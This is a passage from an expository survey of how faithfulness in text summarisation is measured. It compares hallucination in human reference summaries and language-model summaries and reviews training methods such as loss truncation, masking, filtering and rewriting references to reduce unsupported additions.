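Maynez and colleagues applied such a classifier to the XSum references and to their four systems' summaries. They also tried a question-answering metric, explained in the next part. The last column gives the share of summaries that their annotators judged faithful.

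| Summaries by | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicting | Questions answered correctly | Faithful (annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists (the references) | 32.8% | 47.2% | 20.0% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| BERTS2S | 41.8% | 37.8% | 20.4% | 23.0% | 26.9% |
| PTGEN | 38.4% | 34.4% | 27.2% | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| TRANS2S | 34.6% | 39.8% | 25.6% | 22.4% | 20.7% |
| TCONVS2S | 29.6% | 37.4% | 33.0% | 19.9% | 21.5% |

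The classifier accepted more summaries than the annotators did in every row, by 8 to 15 percentage points. It ranked the rows similarly, except that TRANS2S rose from last place to third. The references came fourth out of five.

The reference summaries also had the largest share of neutral labels, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to journalists adding colour and valid extra information. "Neutral" is a reasonable label for "Cambridgeshire" if the classifier may not use geography, but it is equally reasonable for a claim that an arsonist started the fire, so the label can't separate true additions from inventions.

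This order is defensible as a ranking of how well the article supports each summary, but it would be badly wrong as a ranking of accuracy. The annotators judged only 34.7% of BERTS2S's summaries to be faithful or true, while nearly all the references were presumably true.

### Turning a summary into questions

If a summary is faithful, the source should give the same answers to questions about it. Durmus, He and Diab, in *FEQA*, turned this idea into a metric with four steps:

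1. Hide a name or noun phrase in the summary, such as "1958" in "Sally was born in 1958".
2. Have a language model write a question that the hidden words answer: "When was Sally born?"
3. Have another model answer the question from the source.
4. Compare the two answers by their shared words, using an F1 score as in ROUGE, and average the scores for all the questions.

In one example, a summary says that Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a football match. The program generates the question of who could return along with Reid. The article's answer is Ross Wallace rather than Marney, so the metric detects the mistake.

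This method treats a true addition as an error. If the program hides "Cambridgeshire" in the journalist's sentence and asks where the factory is, the article's answer will probably be "Wimblington". The two answers share no words, so the score is zero, as it would be for the incorrect "Oxfordshire". A supported answer can also lose marks if the wording differs. Durmus and colleagues mention "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump", which name the same person but score 0.5 at best.

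The check can also miss an addition that becomes part of a question, because it doesn't test whether the question assumes something false. One XSum system generated a sentence in which Leeds United recovered from two goals behind to win an EFL Cup first-round match against Huddersfield Town. The annotators had marked part of this sentence as hallucinated. The program generated a question about which team Leeds beat in the first round of the EFL Cup, and the article contained the right name.

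The references scored lowest on question answering in the study by Maynez and colleagues, but this result deserves little weight. They scored less than four percentage points below BERTS2S, on 820 questions about the references and 725 about the system's summaries, so the difference could be due to chance. The question-answering scores were also almost unrelated to the annotators' judgements.

Durmus and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about which kind of metric works. The table shows Spearman's correlation with human judgements of faithfulness.

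| Study and dataset | Entailment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, XSum | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Durmus and colleagues, XSum | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| Durmus and colleagues, CNN/DM | 0.04 | 0.28 |

The two studies used different models for both tasks, and Durmus and colleagues left out sentences that were copied or made no sense. Their entailment classifier was an older network, and they suspect that it relied on shared words. It gave a probability of 73% to a summary saying that inspectors had rated a hospital ward in Wrexham "inadequate". The article said only that staff at a Wrexham hospital were under "considerable pressure" while ambulances waited outside. How well entailment or question answering measures faithfulness therefore depends on the particular model and the summaries being judged.

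### Splitting a summary into claims

Newer metrics break a text into short claims, check each one and report the share with support. The journalist's sentence about the fire might become:

- There was a fire.
- An investigation into its cause has begun.
- It severely damaged a factory.
- The factory makes plastics.
- The factory is in Cambridgeshire.

The article supports only the first claim, so the sentence scores 0.2. If the checker also accepts the report in the Wisbech Standard as evidence, the claims about plastics and the county pass too, and the score rises to 0.6. "Oxfordshire" would fail with or without that report. Outside evidence can therefore separate a true addition from a false one, which neither of the other methods can do with the article alone.

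Programs differ in how they carry out these steps. Liu and colleagues used four of them in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, their comparison of human and machine summaries:

| Program | What it does with the claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Labels each claim as supported or not, using a reliable knowledge source | Share supported |
| SAFE | Rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops irrelevant ones and runs up to five rounds of Google searches on each of the rest | Share supported, among those judged supported or unsupported |
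| VeriScore | Keeps only claims that someone could verify, and looks at the top five search results for each | Average of scores from 0 to 1 |
| FaStFact | Labels a claim immediately if the model is very confident about it, and checks the others against full web pages | Share supported |

All four scores depend on how the program divides the text into claims. If it had treated "a fire at a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire" as one claim, the article would have supported none of the claims in the journalist's sentence. A system can also raise its average by adding claims that are obviously correct. For example, the article supports every claim in "There was a fire. It was at Plasgran. Plasgran is in Wimblington", but this is a poor summary.

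### A copied sentence gets full marks

The easiest way to do well on any of these metrics is to copy from the article. As Maynez and colleagues warned, an article always entails its own first sentence. It should also contain the right answer to every question about that sentence and support every claim in it. A program that prints each article's first sentence could therefore get a nearly perfect score without summarising anything.

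Existing systems copied far more than people did. Durmus and colleagues found that one system trained on CNN/DM copied 35% of its sentences whole from the article, and another 34% were unbroken pieces of an article sentence. For the human-written highlights, the figures were 1.4% and 2.1%. A metric that rewards copying therefore puts human writers at a disadvantage even when they add no facts.

Copying sentences from the source doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas et al., 2022) includes a summary made of sentences from an article about the energy company PG&E. The summary quotes California's utilities commission, which had ordered PG&E to pay a record penalty, and then adds another quotation, "we have worked hard to do the right thing". PG&E's chief executive said this in the article,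 but a reader of the summary would think the commission did. A program that checked the sentences one at a time would find both quotations in the article. SAFE's rewriting step might catch the mistake if it took "we" to mean the commission, as a reader would.

Tam and colleagues wanted to know whether language models themselves favour faithful summaries. They gave each model an article with two summaries, one faithful and one not, and calculated how much the article raised the probability of each summary's words:

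score = average over the words of [log P(word | article, earlier words) − log P(word | earlier words)]

The score works as a source-based metric because it is high when the article makes the summary easier to predict. Cao and colleagues' detector compares probabilities in a similar way.

For XSum, the unfaithful summaries came from models that write new sentences, and the language model BLOOM scored the faithful summary higher in 72.4% of pairs. For CNN/DM, the unfaithful summaries consisted of sentences copied from the article, and BLOOM scored the faithful one higher in only 9.6% of pairs. Copied sentences are very easy to predict from the article, and for BLOOM this nearly always outweighed the misleading way they were combined.

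### What a strict editor removes

Tam and colleagues used human references as the faithful summaries in this experiment, but they had to edit most of the XSum ones first. Four of the researchers read the references for 500 XSum articles and 100 CNN/DM articles, with two judging each reference. They removed or changed anything that the article did not imply. Their guidelines allowed annotators to use common sense but no other outside knowledge, such as the capital of a country.

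Tam and colleagues edited roughly 90% of the XSum references and 30% of the CNN/DM references under this rule. Both figures are higher than the earlier counts of unsupported references (55% to 77% for XSum and 18% to 25% for CNN/DM), probably because the rule was stricter. They report that the material they removed was usually true.

In one reference, a British man was missing in Vietnam after falling while trying to climb "the country's highest mountain". The article names the mountain, Fansipan, and gives its height, but does not mention that it is the highest. The editors changed the phrase to "a mountain". Another reference described a five-year-old girl found with her dead father in a crashed car that had been in a ditch "for some time". The editors reduced it to "A girl has been found in a crashed car."

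The second edit is safer than the original, but it leaves out the death, which is the main news. A source-based metric would score the edited sentence higher because it doesn't account for what a summary omits.

How often BLOOM scored the edited XSum reference above the original depended on the scoring formula. It did so 84.9% of the time with the formula above, but only 26.5% of the time when Tam and colleagues used just the first half, the average log probability given the article. That half also gives higher scores to wording that would be likely without the article, so it doesn't isolate what the article contributes.

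### Do people hallucinate more than language models?

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, argued that language models had made most conventional research on summarisation unnecessary. They collected 50 recent examples for each of five tasks, so that the models could not have seen them in training. Annotators preferred the models' summaries to the human references in all five tasks. They also marked hallucinated sentences in the references and in GPT-4's summaries.

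| Task | GPT-4 | Human references | Extrinsic share of the human hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 13 | 62% |
| Several news articles together | 5 | 62 | 73% |
| English articles summarised in Chinese | 16 | 15 | 33% |
| Dialogue | 5 | 15 | 53% |
| Computer code | 9 | 46 | 89% |

The references contained 151 hallucinated sentences and GPT-4's summaries contained 43. Two tasks, summarizing code and summarizing groups of news articles, account for 94 of the 108 extra sentences in the references. The published shares imply that about 107 of the human hallucinations were extrinsic, compared with about 17 of GPT-4's, so most of the difference is material missing from the source.

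Pu and colleagues did not check whether this material was true. They describe the results as evidence that the models' summaries are more factual, but the counts only measure support from the source. In one of their examples, an article about a death at a Disneyland parking structure calls it the second such incident "in the last several months", while the human highlights give "three months". They class this as an error, though the journalist may have known the date of the earlier death. They also do not give the total number of sentences, so a difference in length could explain part of the gap.

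Other results fit the same pattern, including the crowd ratings in which most language models scored higher than the XSum references on faithfulness. Liu and colleagues cite the study by Tam and colleagues as having found language models more consistent than people. But that study tested whether models could recognise a faithful summary and did not compare how often people and models hallucinate, so it does not belong with these results.

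### Five more datasets

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* appeared in June 2026 as a direct reply to Pu and colleagues. It compares human references with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, which the researchers used between March and May 2026. The table gives the average score from the four claim-checking programs when the source was the only evidence.

| Dataset | Source | Human reference | People | Models |
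|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | Editors' synopses | 0.843 | 0.771–0.789 |
| SciNews | Research papers | News articles for general readers | 0.689 | 0.724–0.752 |
| DiverseSumm | Several news articles about one event | A combined summary | 0.816 | 0.737–0.763 |
| VISTA | Recorded conference talks | Abstracts of the papers | 0.798 | 0.721–0.748 |
| EurLexSum | EU legal documents in 24 languages | Official summaries | 0.850 | 0.779–0.803 |

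People scored higher than every model on four datasets and lower than every model on SciNews. When Liu and colleagues also let the programs search the web, people led on all five datasets, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13.

The source-only result for DiverseSumm is the most surprising, because Pu and colleagues had found 62 hallucinated sentences in human summaries of groups of news articles and only five in GPT-4's. A difference between the references seems a better explanation than a decline in the models, since the newer ones are unlikely to be worse than GPT-4 at such a basic task. Pu and colleagues collected their human summaries from the same kinds of websites as the older datasets, so the writers, like the BBC's journalists, may have had information from outside the articles or purposes other than summarizing them.

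Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for why people preferred the models' summaries in earlier studies. They argue that fluent writing can hide missing content when annotators give only an overall preference, so they had their own annotators rate informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately. But those annotators also ranked the summaries by overall quality, and they placed the human reference above each model's summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Asking for an overall judgement therefore can't by itself explain why the earlier annotators chose the models. Rating the separate qualities first may have affected the newer annotators' overall ranking.

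The absolute scores are harder to interpret than their order. If the scores were correct, about a quarter of the claims in the models' news summaries would have no support in the articles. The programs probably missed some of the evidence, especially in the novels, which can be more than 100,000 characters long.

The four checking programs may also have accepted facts that the source did not contain. Bendahman and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the names in expert summaries of EU acts were absent from the acts, yet the official summaries in EurLexSum got the highest score in the table. Names are only part of a summary's content, and some of the missing ones may have been in the act in another form. But GPT-5.4 did the checking for all four programs, and in VeriGray its predecessor GPT-5 labelled most statements that needed outside knowledge as supported by the document. FaStFact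 also has a step in which the model approves claims without looking at evidence, and Liu and colleagues changed nothing except turning off web searches for the source-only test. A well-known fact, such as an amendment to an EU regulation, could therefore have passed because GPT-5.4 already knew it.

### Could the web search have found the reference?

The SciNews result is the most relevant to true additions, because it is the only one that reversed when the programs could use the web. Liu and colleagues conclude that the source-only check had mainly penalized legitimate background information. The programs may instead have found the human reference online and used it as evidence for its own claims.

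Each SciNews reference is a published news article, so a search for evidence about its claims may well return the article itself. If the article says that a protein helps cells repair damage, the program would then mark that claim as supported, even if the journalist had misunderstood the paper. The article supports every claim in the reference, but it could support a model's summary only where the summary agreed with the journalist.

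The danger is greater for datasets whose reference summaries are easy to find online. The official summaries of EU legislation are on the EUR-Lex website, and anyone can find the abstract of a published paper. Liu and colleagues describe how each program searches, but they don't mention any step that excludes the reference or copies of it. FaStFact is particularly at risk because it reads whole web pages.

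This can't explain why people led on the other four datasets, because people were already about 0.06 ahead of the models' average without the web. It could explain some or all of the recovery on SciNews, but the published results don't show how much.

Another part of the study avoids the problem by using new summaries that could not have been online. Liu and colleagues hired 81 people to write 120 of them, 24 for each dataset. The writers had up to two hours for each summary and could consult reference works but not AI tools. Human raters then compared these summaries with the models' and scored them for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. On SciNews, the new summaries scored 0.45 points above the models' average, while the original references for the same papers scored 0.37 above it.

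This is good evidence that the human advantage doesn't depend on finding the reference online. But it comes from raters, who could count generally accepted background knowledge in a summary's favour. Liu and colleagues did not report running the four programs on the new summaries, which would be a simple test. If giving the programs web search also moved the new SciNews summaries from behind the models to ahead of them, the true additions would be the likely reason. The researchers could also repeat the original test while blocking the reference's own page and any copies.

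### Did the instructions allow additions?

The instructions for four datasets prohibited the models from adding information absent from the source. The SciNews instructions called for explaining technical terms and using analogies where helpful, but prohibited strengthening the source paper's claims.

The people who wrote the original references did not work from these instructions. A science journalist could describe earlier research or explain why a disease matters. A model that did the same in a news summary for DiverseSumm would have broken its instructions, even if web evidence supported everything it added. The test with web evidence therefore compared people who were free to add useful facts with models that, on most of the datasets, were told not to.

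Giving the models more freedom did not help them in a smaller test with 120 sources. Liu and colleagues replaced the detailed instructions with a single sentence asking for a summary, and raters judged the human summary more faithful 74% of the time, up from 68%. The short instruction removed the ban, but it also removed all the other guidance on what to include. When the models instead had to check and revise a first draft, that figure fell to 64%.

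The newly written summaries give a fairer comparison because their writers received the same detailed instructions as the models. Raters found these summaries more faithful than the models' summaries on all five datasets, by 0.32 to 0.45 points, though the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain with only 24 summaries per dataset.

### Do people add context while models fabricate?

Liu and colleagues explain their findings by saying that people more often add outside information as "intentional contextualization", while models more often add it through "generation-time fabrication". If so, a source-only check is unfair to people, because it penalizes useful context and invention equally.

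They support this explanation with citations to earlier work and with the recovery on SciNews, but they did not measure whether it holds. That would require sorting the claims the source doesn't support into true and false, separately for people and for each model. The four programs already produce nearly all the data needed. A claim that fails with the source alone but passes with the web is probably a true addition, and one that fails both times is either false or impossible to confirm. The paper reports total scores and doesn't make this comparison.

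Other evidence suggests that models add true information too. About half of the unsupported names, dates and numbers that Cao and colleagues examined in BART's summaries were correct. In VeriGray, GPT-5 produced more sentences that outside knowledge could confirm than sentences that were fabricated or contradicted the source. Neither study tested human writers in the same way, so what people add may still be true more often than what models add.

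Checking an addition with a search engine doesn't show whether the writer added it intentionally. A journalist can add a correct county out of habit, and a writer who carefully provides context can get a detail wrong. Whether the addition is true matters much more to someone reading the summary.

Liu and colleagues also define a genuine hallucination more broadly than the evidence allows, as any claim that nobody can verify against a credible source of knowledge. If a patient tells a doctor something at the bedside and nobody writes it down, the doctor's correct report of it counts as a hallucination by this standard.

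### A paper as its own test case

In one example, Liu and colleagues check the summaries by hand. They gave the five models the text of their own paper, asked for an abstract, and compared the results with the abstract they had written. They list eight errors in the models' abstracts. For instance, Claude's abstract gives the measure of agreement as Cohen's kappa, when the researchers had used Krippendorff's alpha, and the number of linguistic measures as eight instead of seven. These errors misreport the source itself, so outside evidence could not make them correct.

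One of the eight is less clear, because Gemini's sentence and the correction are each about half right. The paper examines what happens when models help to grade their own summaries. Gemini wrote that this mainly raised their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues mark the sentence as wrong and give coherence and conciseness as the correct answer. But in their own table, including the models' own grades reduced the human lead in faithfulness by 0.14 points on average, compared with 0.08 for coherence and 0.07 for conciseness. Informativeness changed least, by 0.06.

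The human abstract also goes beyond its paper when it states that human references are more reliable "particularly for claims involving reasoning or synthesis". The paper reports results by dataset, language, program and model, but none that separate claims involving reasoning from other claims. The researchers may have seen this pattern in their data or taken it from earlier work they cite on errors of this kind, but a strict annotator who had only the paper would have to mark the clause as unsupported. The example lists no errors in the human version.

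The paper shows that even experts can disagree with their own source when they check a summary by hand, and that the writer of a reference may be the least likely to notice an addition. One paper can't show how often people or models make such mistakes.

### What a leaderboard counts

Companies and researchers also use source-based checks to rank language models publicly. Vectara, a software company, runs a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarizing a fixed set of passages. It has since replaced the original passages with a larger, harder set meant to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

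Harder passages can reveal more mistakes, but evaluators still have to decide whether to count "Cambridgeshire" as one. That decision can change how models rank, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Phi-3-mini in FaithBench, which used summaries from Vectara's earlier leaderboard.

A single hallucination rate on a leaderboard doesn't show whether a low-ranked model makes things up or explains too much. A strict rule also encourages developers to build models that copy, unless the leaderboard also measures coverage. Leaderboards would be more useful if they published separate rates for statements that contradict the passage, additions that outside evidence confirms, and additions that it doesn't, along with a measure of how much of the passage each summary covers. The search for outside evidence would have to exclude reference summaries of the same text.

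## What do models learn from such references, and can the references be repaired?

Developers also train models on references, and a model trained on references with unsupported details tends to add unsupported details of its own. Researchers have tried to prevent this by discarding the worst references, ignoring parts of them, rewriting them, or replacing them.

### Why training rewards a guess

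Training raises the log probability of the reference's words y₁, y₂ and so on, given the source D. With its sign reversed, this quantity is called the loss:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, D)

The loss falls whether or not D supports the word that becomes more probable.

Suppose a model has learned too little geography to identify the counties of the villages in ten articles. Seven of the references name Cambridgeshire and three name Oxfordshire. The table shows the average loss on the county's name (using natural logarithms) for four ways of dividing the probability.

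| What the model does | P(Cambridgeshire) | P(Oxfordshire) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always leaves the county out | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Treats the counties as equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Matches their frequency in the references | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Nearly always names Cambridgeshire | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies, and by far the highest when the model leaves the county out. A trained model that always writes the most probable name would put all ten villages in Cambridgeshire and be wrong about three.

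If the model had learned where the villages are and gave the right county a probability of 0.95 each time, the loss would fall further, to 0.05. So training rewards a true addition more than a guess, but it still rewards guessing when the model hasn't learned the answer.

How often references include the detail also matters. If only half of the references about such villages named a county, the best probabilities would be 0.5 for no county, 0.35 for Cambridgeshire and 0.15 for Oxfordshire. A model that always chose the most probable option would leave the county out. Real training is much more complicated, but this may be one reason the occasional additions in CNN/DM do less harm than the frequent ones in XSum.

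*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) gives an example from Gigaword. An article reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and the headline adds that businesses can get it on Thursday. A model that gives "Thursday" a high probability here must also often invent dates for other articles. Such references can't be ignored in training, because the total loss is infinite if the model gives even one reference a probability of zero.

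Models can also learn to include a phrase whose details they have to guess. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, found that some plain-language summaries of Cochrane reviews state how recent the evidence is, although the source gives no date. Models trained on these summaries learned to add such statements, with incorrect dates.

### Five examples are enough

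A model can learn to hallucinate from references in its prompt, without being trained on them. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, researchers gave models five articles with their references as examples to imitate. The table shows how this changed the faithfulness ratings of five OpenAI models. The "Instruct" models had further training in following instructions.

| Model | CNN/DM, no examples | CNN/DM, five examples | XSum, no examples | XSum, five examples |
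|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Instruct Curie | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Instruct Ada | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Every model became less faithful when given XSum references as examples. The CNN/DM references made little difference to the Instruct models and greatly helped the other two, which often failed to follow the instruction without examples. The loss of faithfulness therefore comes from the XSum references rather than from the use of examples in general. The XSum references also taught the models something useful, since Instruct Davinci's coherence on XSum rose from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5.

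The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on only five pairs. The researchers also chose short articles to save space. These had 50 to 150 tokens (words or parts of words), while the average XSum article has 431 words. Such short articles probably support less of their references, so more typical pairs might have done less harm.

### Training on doctors' summaries

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular task, can have a larger effect. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, with a version fine-tuned on summaries written by clinicians. The task was to turn a doctor's account of a hospital stay into a plain-language summary for the patient. The data came from MIMIC-IV-Note, a database from the same Boston hospital as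 MIMIC-III.

Two clinicians independently marked the hallucinations without knowing which model had written each summary, and the team then resolved their disagreements.

| Type of hallucination | Original model | Fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported medical conditions | 8 | 15 |
| Unsupported procedures | 2 | 11 |
| Unsupported medications | 1 | 8 |
| Other unsupported details | 10 | 16 |
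| Contradictions of the source | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 29 | 57 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the total, and all of the increase was in unsupported details rather than contradictions of the source. The model therefore seems to have learned to add information rather than to misread. The clinicians rated its writing as more fluent (4.53 out of 5, up from 4.05) but less consistent with the source (3.03, down from 4.08), so a patient might trust the less consistent summary more.

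Seethakantha and colleagues don't report how many summaries the clinicians read. If they read one for each of the 20 hospital stays in the benchmark, the average was about 1.5 hallucinations per summary before fine-tuning and 2.9 after. Total counts also put longer or more detailed summaries at a disadvantage. GPT-5, without fine-tuning, had 36 hallucinations, more than the original Llama model, but its summaries scored much higher for relevance (4.08 against 3.23).

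This comparison can't show that the doctors' additions caused the increase, because fine-tuning changes a model in other ways too. A better test is to fine-tune two copies of the same model, one with the additions and one without.

### Removing the additions by hand

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, corrected 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. As in the later study, the only source was the doctor's account of the hospital stay. Two medical students working in a hospital marked 286 hallucinations, which the researchers removed or replaced. The students accepted general medical advice, such as taking medication as prescribed, even if the source didn't mention it.

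The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. They also prompted GPT-4 with five example summaries, either all original or all cleaned. The students then marked the models' summaries of 20 other hospital stays.

| Model | References used | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
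| Llama 2 70B | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the references reduced Llama's hallucinations by 40% without making it omit more key facts. Because the original and cleaned references were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that models learn to hallucinate from the unsupported additions. The differences for GPT-4 are small enough to be due to chance. But cleaned examples worked about as well as no examples, so cleaning may have helped GPT-4 mainly by avoiding the harm done by the original references.

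Each student spent 30 hours marking the 100 original summaries and another six discussing the marks to reach agreement, since they had independently agreed on only about half of them. At that pace, XSum's 204,045 training pairs would take each annotator about 73,000 hours, although a one-sentence news summary should take much less time than a medical one.

Hegselmann and colleagues stress that the doctors' additions usually aren't errors. The researchers removed these additions only because a model can't learn where the information came from.

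### What the automatic repairs change

Larger datasets need automatic repairs. The table shows what each kind would do with the Wimblington article and the journalist's sentence.

| Repair | Effect on this training pair |
|---|---|
| Drop high-loss examples | Discard the pair if the model finds the sentence hard to predict |
| Ignore unsupported words | Keep the sentence, but don't train the model to predict "plastics" or "Cambridgeshire" |
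| Filter whole pairs | Discard the pair if software finds too little support in the article |
| Rewrite the reference | Change the sentence to something like "Firefighters have fought a large fire in Wimblington" |
| Supply the missing knowledge | Keep the sentence and tell the model that Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire |
| Replace the reference | Use a language model's summary of the article instead |

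### Dropping high-loss examples

Kang and Hashimoto read 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% contained new facts. A model's average loss was 34.3 on these headlines and 20.5 on the others. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained new facts, so a high loss can be an easy-to-compute warning sign.

The loss truncation method first trains the model normally on all the data. It then keeps a record of recent losses and skips any example whose loss is among the highest. For Gigaword, it skipped the top 60%.

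Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Headlines from the new method averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best ordinary method and 3.63 for the human-written headlines. But the new method also included a second step, in which the model generated many candidates and the researchers picked one at random from the most probable tenth, so the ratings don't show how much truncation alone contributed. The second step also made the headlines much more alike, lowering a diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12.

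Kang and Hashimoto also offer a mathematical guarantee. Let T measure how well an ideal classifier could tell the model's text from human text, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). If training drops a fraction c of the data, then

T² ≤ ½ KL + 2c + c²

Here KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the remaining references, and it is never negative. When c is 0.6, the setting used on Gigaword, the last two terms add up to 1.56. T² can't be more than 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit it any further.

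Truncation helped much less on XSum. Flores and Cohan counted summaries with at least one name, date or number missing from the article. The share fell only from 76.9% to 72.6%. (The first figure happens to match the share of hallucinated XSum references that Maynez and colleagues found.)

The method assumes that unsupported references are harder to predict, but in XSum the difference was tiny. After one round of training, the average loss was 0.049 for references with unsupported names and 0.043 for the rest. On the names themselves, the loss was lower for unsupported names (0.946) than for supported ones (1.354), the opposite of what the method assumes. One likely reason is that the model had been trained on XSum before the experiment and had learned the usual additions. Some additions may also be easy to guess, since a British news story is much more likely to mention England than any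 particular person in the article.

Flores and Cohan then discarded every XSum pair whose reference had an unsupported name, date or number. This removed nearly half of the training data, yet 69.3% of the resulting summaries still had an unsupported detail. The model's earlier training on XSum may again be part of the reason, because cleaner data can't easily undo what a model has already learned.

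Deleting only the sentence with the unsupported detail from CNN/DM references cut the rate from 68.1% to 32.0% and removed fewer than 1% of the pairs. The shorter references may also have led to shorter summaries, with fewer chances for an error. XSum references have only one sentence, so deleting it leaves nothing to learn from.

### Ignoring unsupported words

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, keep the sentence but leave its unsupported words out of the loss:

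loss = −Σₜ Mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, D)

Mₜ is 1 if the article supports the word and 0 if it doesn't. If Mₜ is 0 for "Cambridgeshire", training doesn't reward the model for predicting the county.

A detector sets these values by judging whether the article supports each link between grammatically connected words. Goyal and Durrett trained it on 2,000 of the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated word by word. They then compared three ways of training a summariser on 50,000 XSum pairs.

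| Training method | Summaries the detector rejected | Human votes for "factual" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 70.9% | 39.1% |
| Ignoring unsupported words | 61.4% | 46.5% |

The detector's results are partly circular, because the same detector determined which words to ignore. The human votes are more convincing, but they cover only 50 articles, each judged by seven crowd workers. More than half of the votes still went against the best method's summaries.

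The detector also makes many mistakes. In a test, it found 84% of the unsupported words, but 38% of the words it flagged were supported. The summariser therefore doesn't learn from some of the supported words in the references.

Guo and colleagues object that ignoring isolated words may cause problems because a language model uses each word as context for the next. In the fire reference, if the detector flags only the county, the model still learns to write "a factory in" but gets no guidance about what should follow, so it might add a county anyway. The detector checks linked words, so it may also flag "in".

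A variant in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) needs no annotated data. The model trains normally for 5,000 steps, then ignores the words with the highest loss for another 5,000. This made the summaries more factual without making them copy more from the source. But the method depends on unsupported words having a high loss, which was not true of the names that Flores and Cohan studied in XSum.

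*FactPEGASUS* (2022) edits unsupported names out of the references before training. Its most aggressive version simply deletes them, which can leave an ungrammatical sentence, such as one ending with "a plastics factory in".

### Filtering whole pairs

Guo and colleagues discard whole document-summary pairs to avoid training on damaged sentences. They scored every training pair in CNN/DM, XSum and XL-Sum with their three automatic measures of support, and removed any pair in the lowest quarter on at least one measure. The remaining dataset, SummFC, has 53% to 58% of the original pairs.

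They fine-tuned the language model BART on all the pairs, on SummFC, and on a random sample of the same size as SummFC. The table shows the results for XSum. Higher is better for every score, so −2.383 is better than −2.452.

| Training data | Word similarity to the article | Probability given the article | Support for linked words | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 204,045 pairs | 0.8944 | −2.452 | 0.420 | 21.78 |
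| Random 58% | 0.8973 | −2.386 | 0.413 | 20.27 |
| SummFC | 0.8982 | −2.383 | 0.447 | 21.50 |

Training on SummFC gave better results than training on the full dataset on all three measures of support. But on two of them, the random selection gave most of the same improvement, even though it should have contained the same proportion of bad references as the full dataset. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training less on XSum rather than from choosing better pairs. The filter had a clear advantage only on the measure of linked words.

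Guo and colleagues used the same three measures to choose the pairs and to judge the results, and they acknowledge that they had no human evaluation. Their results therefore don't show whether a reader would notice the difference.

Filtering also changes what kind of summary the model learns to write. References that copy the article tend to score well on measures of support, so they are more likely to be kept. Filtering may remove a reference that rewords the story and adds one correct county, along with one that adds several details no reader could infer. Discarding the reference about Katie Archibald, for instance, would remove the unsupported venue, but also a good example of rewording "won gold at the Rio Olympics" as "Olympic champion".

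### Rewriting the references

When most of the references have problems, discarding the affected pairs removes most of the data. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022) studied doctors' accounts of hospital stays in MIMIC-III, using all the earlier notes as the source. Only 60% of the medical terms in the references appeared in those notes. Software classed 59% of the sentences as unsupported because they contained a term missing from the notes or were too different from the most relevant passages.

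The researchers trained a program to rewrite unsupported reference sentences. They had no examples of good corrections, so they made some from supported sentences. They damaged these sentences by deleting words and inserting related but wrong medical terms, then trained the program to restore the originals using the notes. For each unsupported reference sentence, the program wrote ten versions that copied the notes to different degrees, and a scoring rule picked one.

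The researchers trained the same summarisation model on each version of the references. This is the most direct comparison of the repairs, but it covers only one kind of text. "Coverage" is the share of the reference's supported medical terms that the new summary includes.

| References used for training | Medical terms not in the notes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| High-loss examples dropped | 36.3% | 47.4% |
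| Unsupported terms ignored | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| Poorly supported references dropped | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Rewritten, closer to the notes | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Rewritten, more freely worded | 5.6% | 57.1% |

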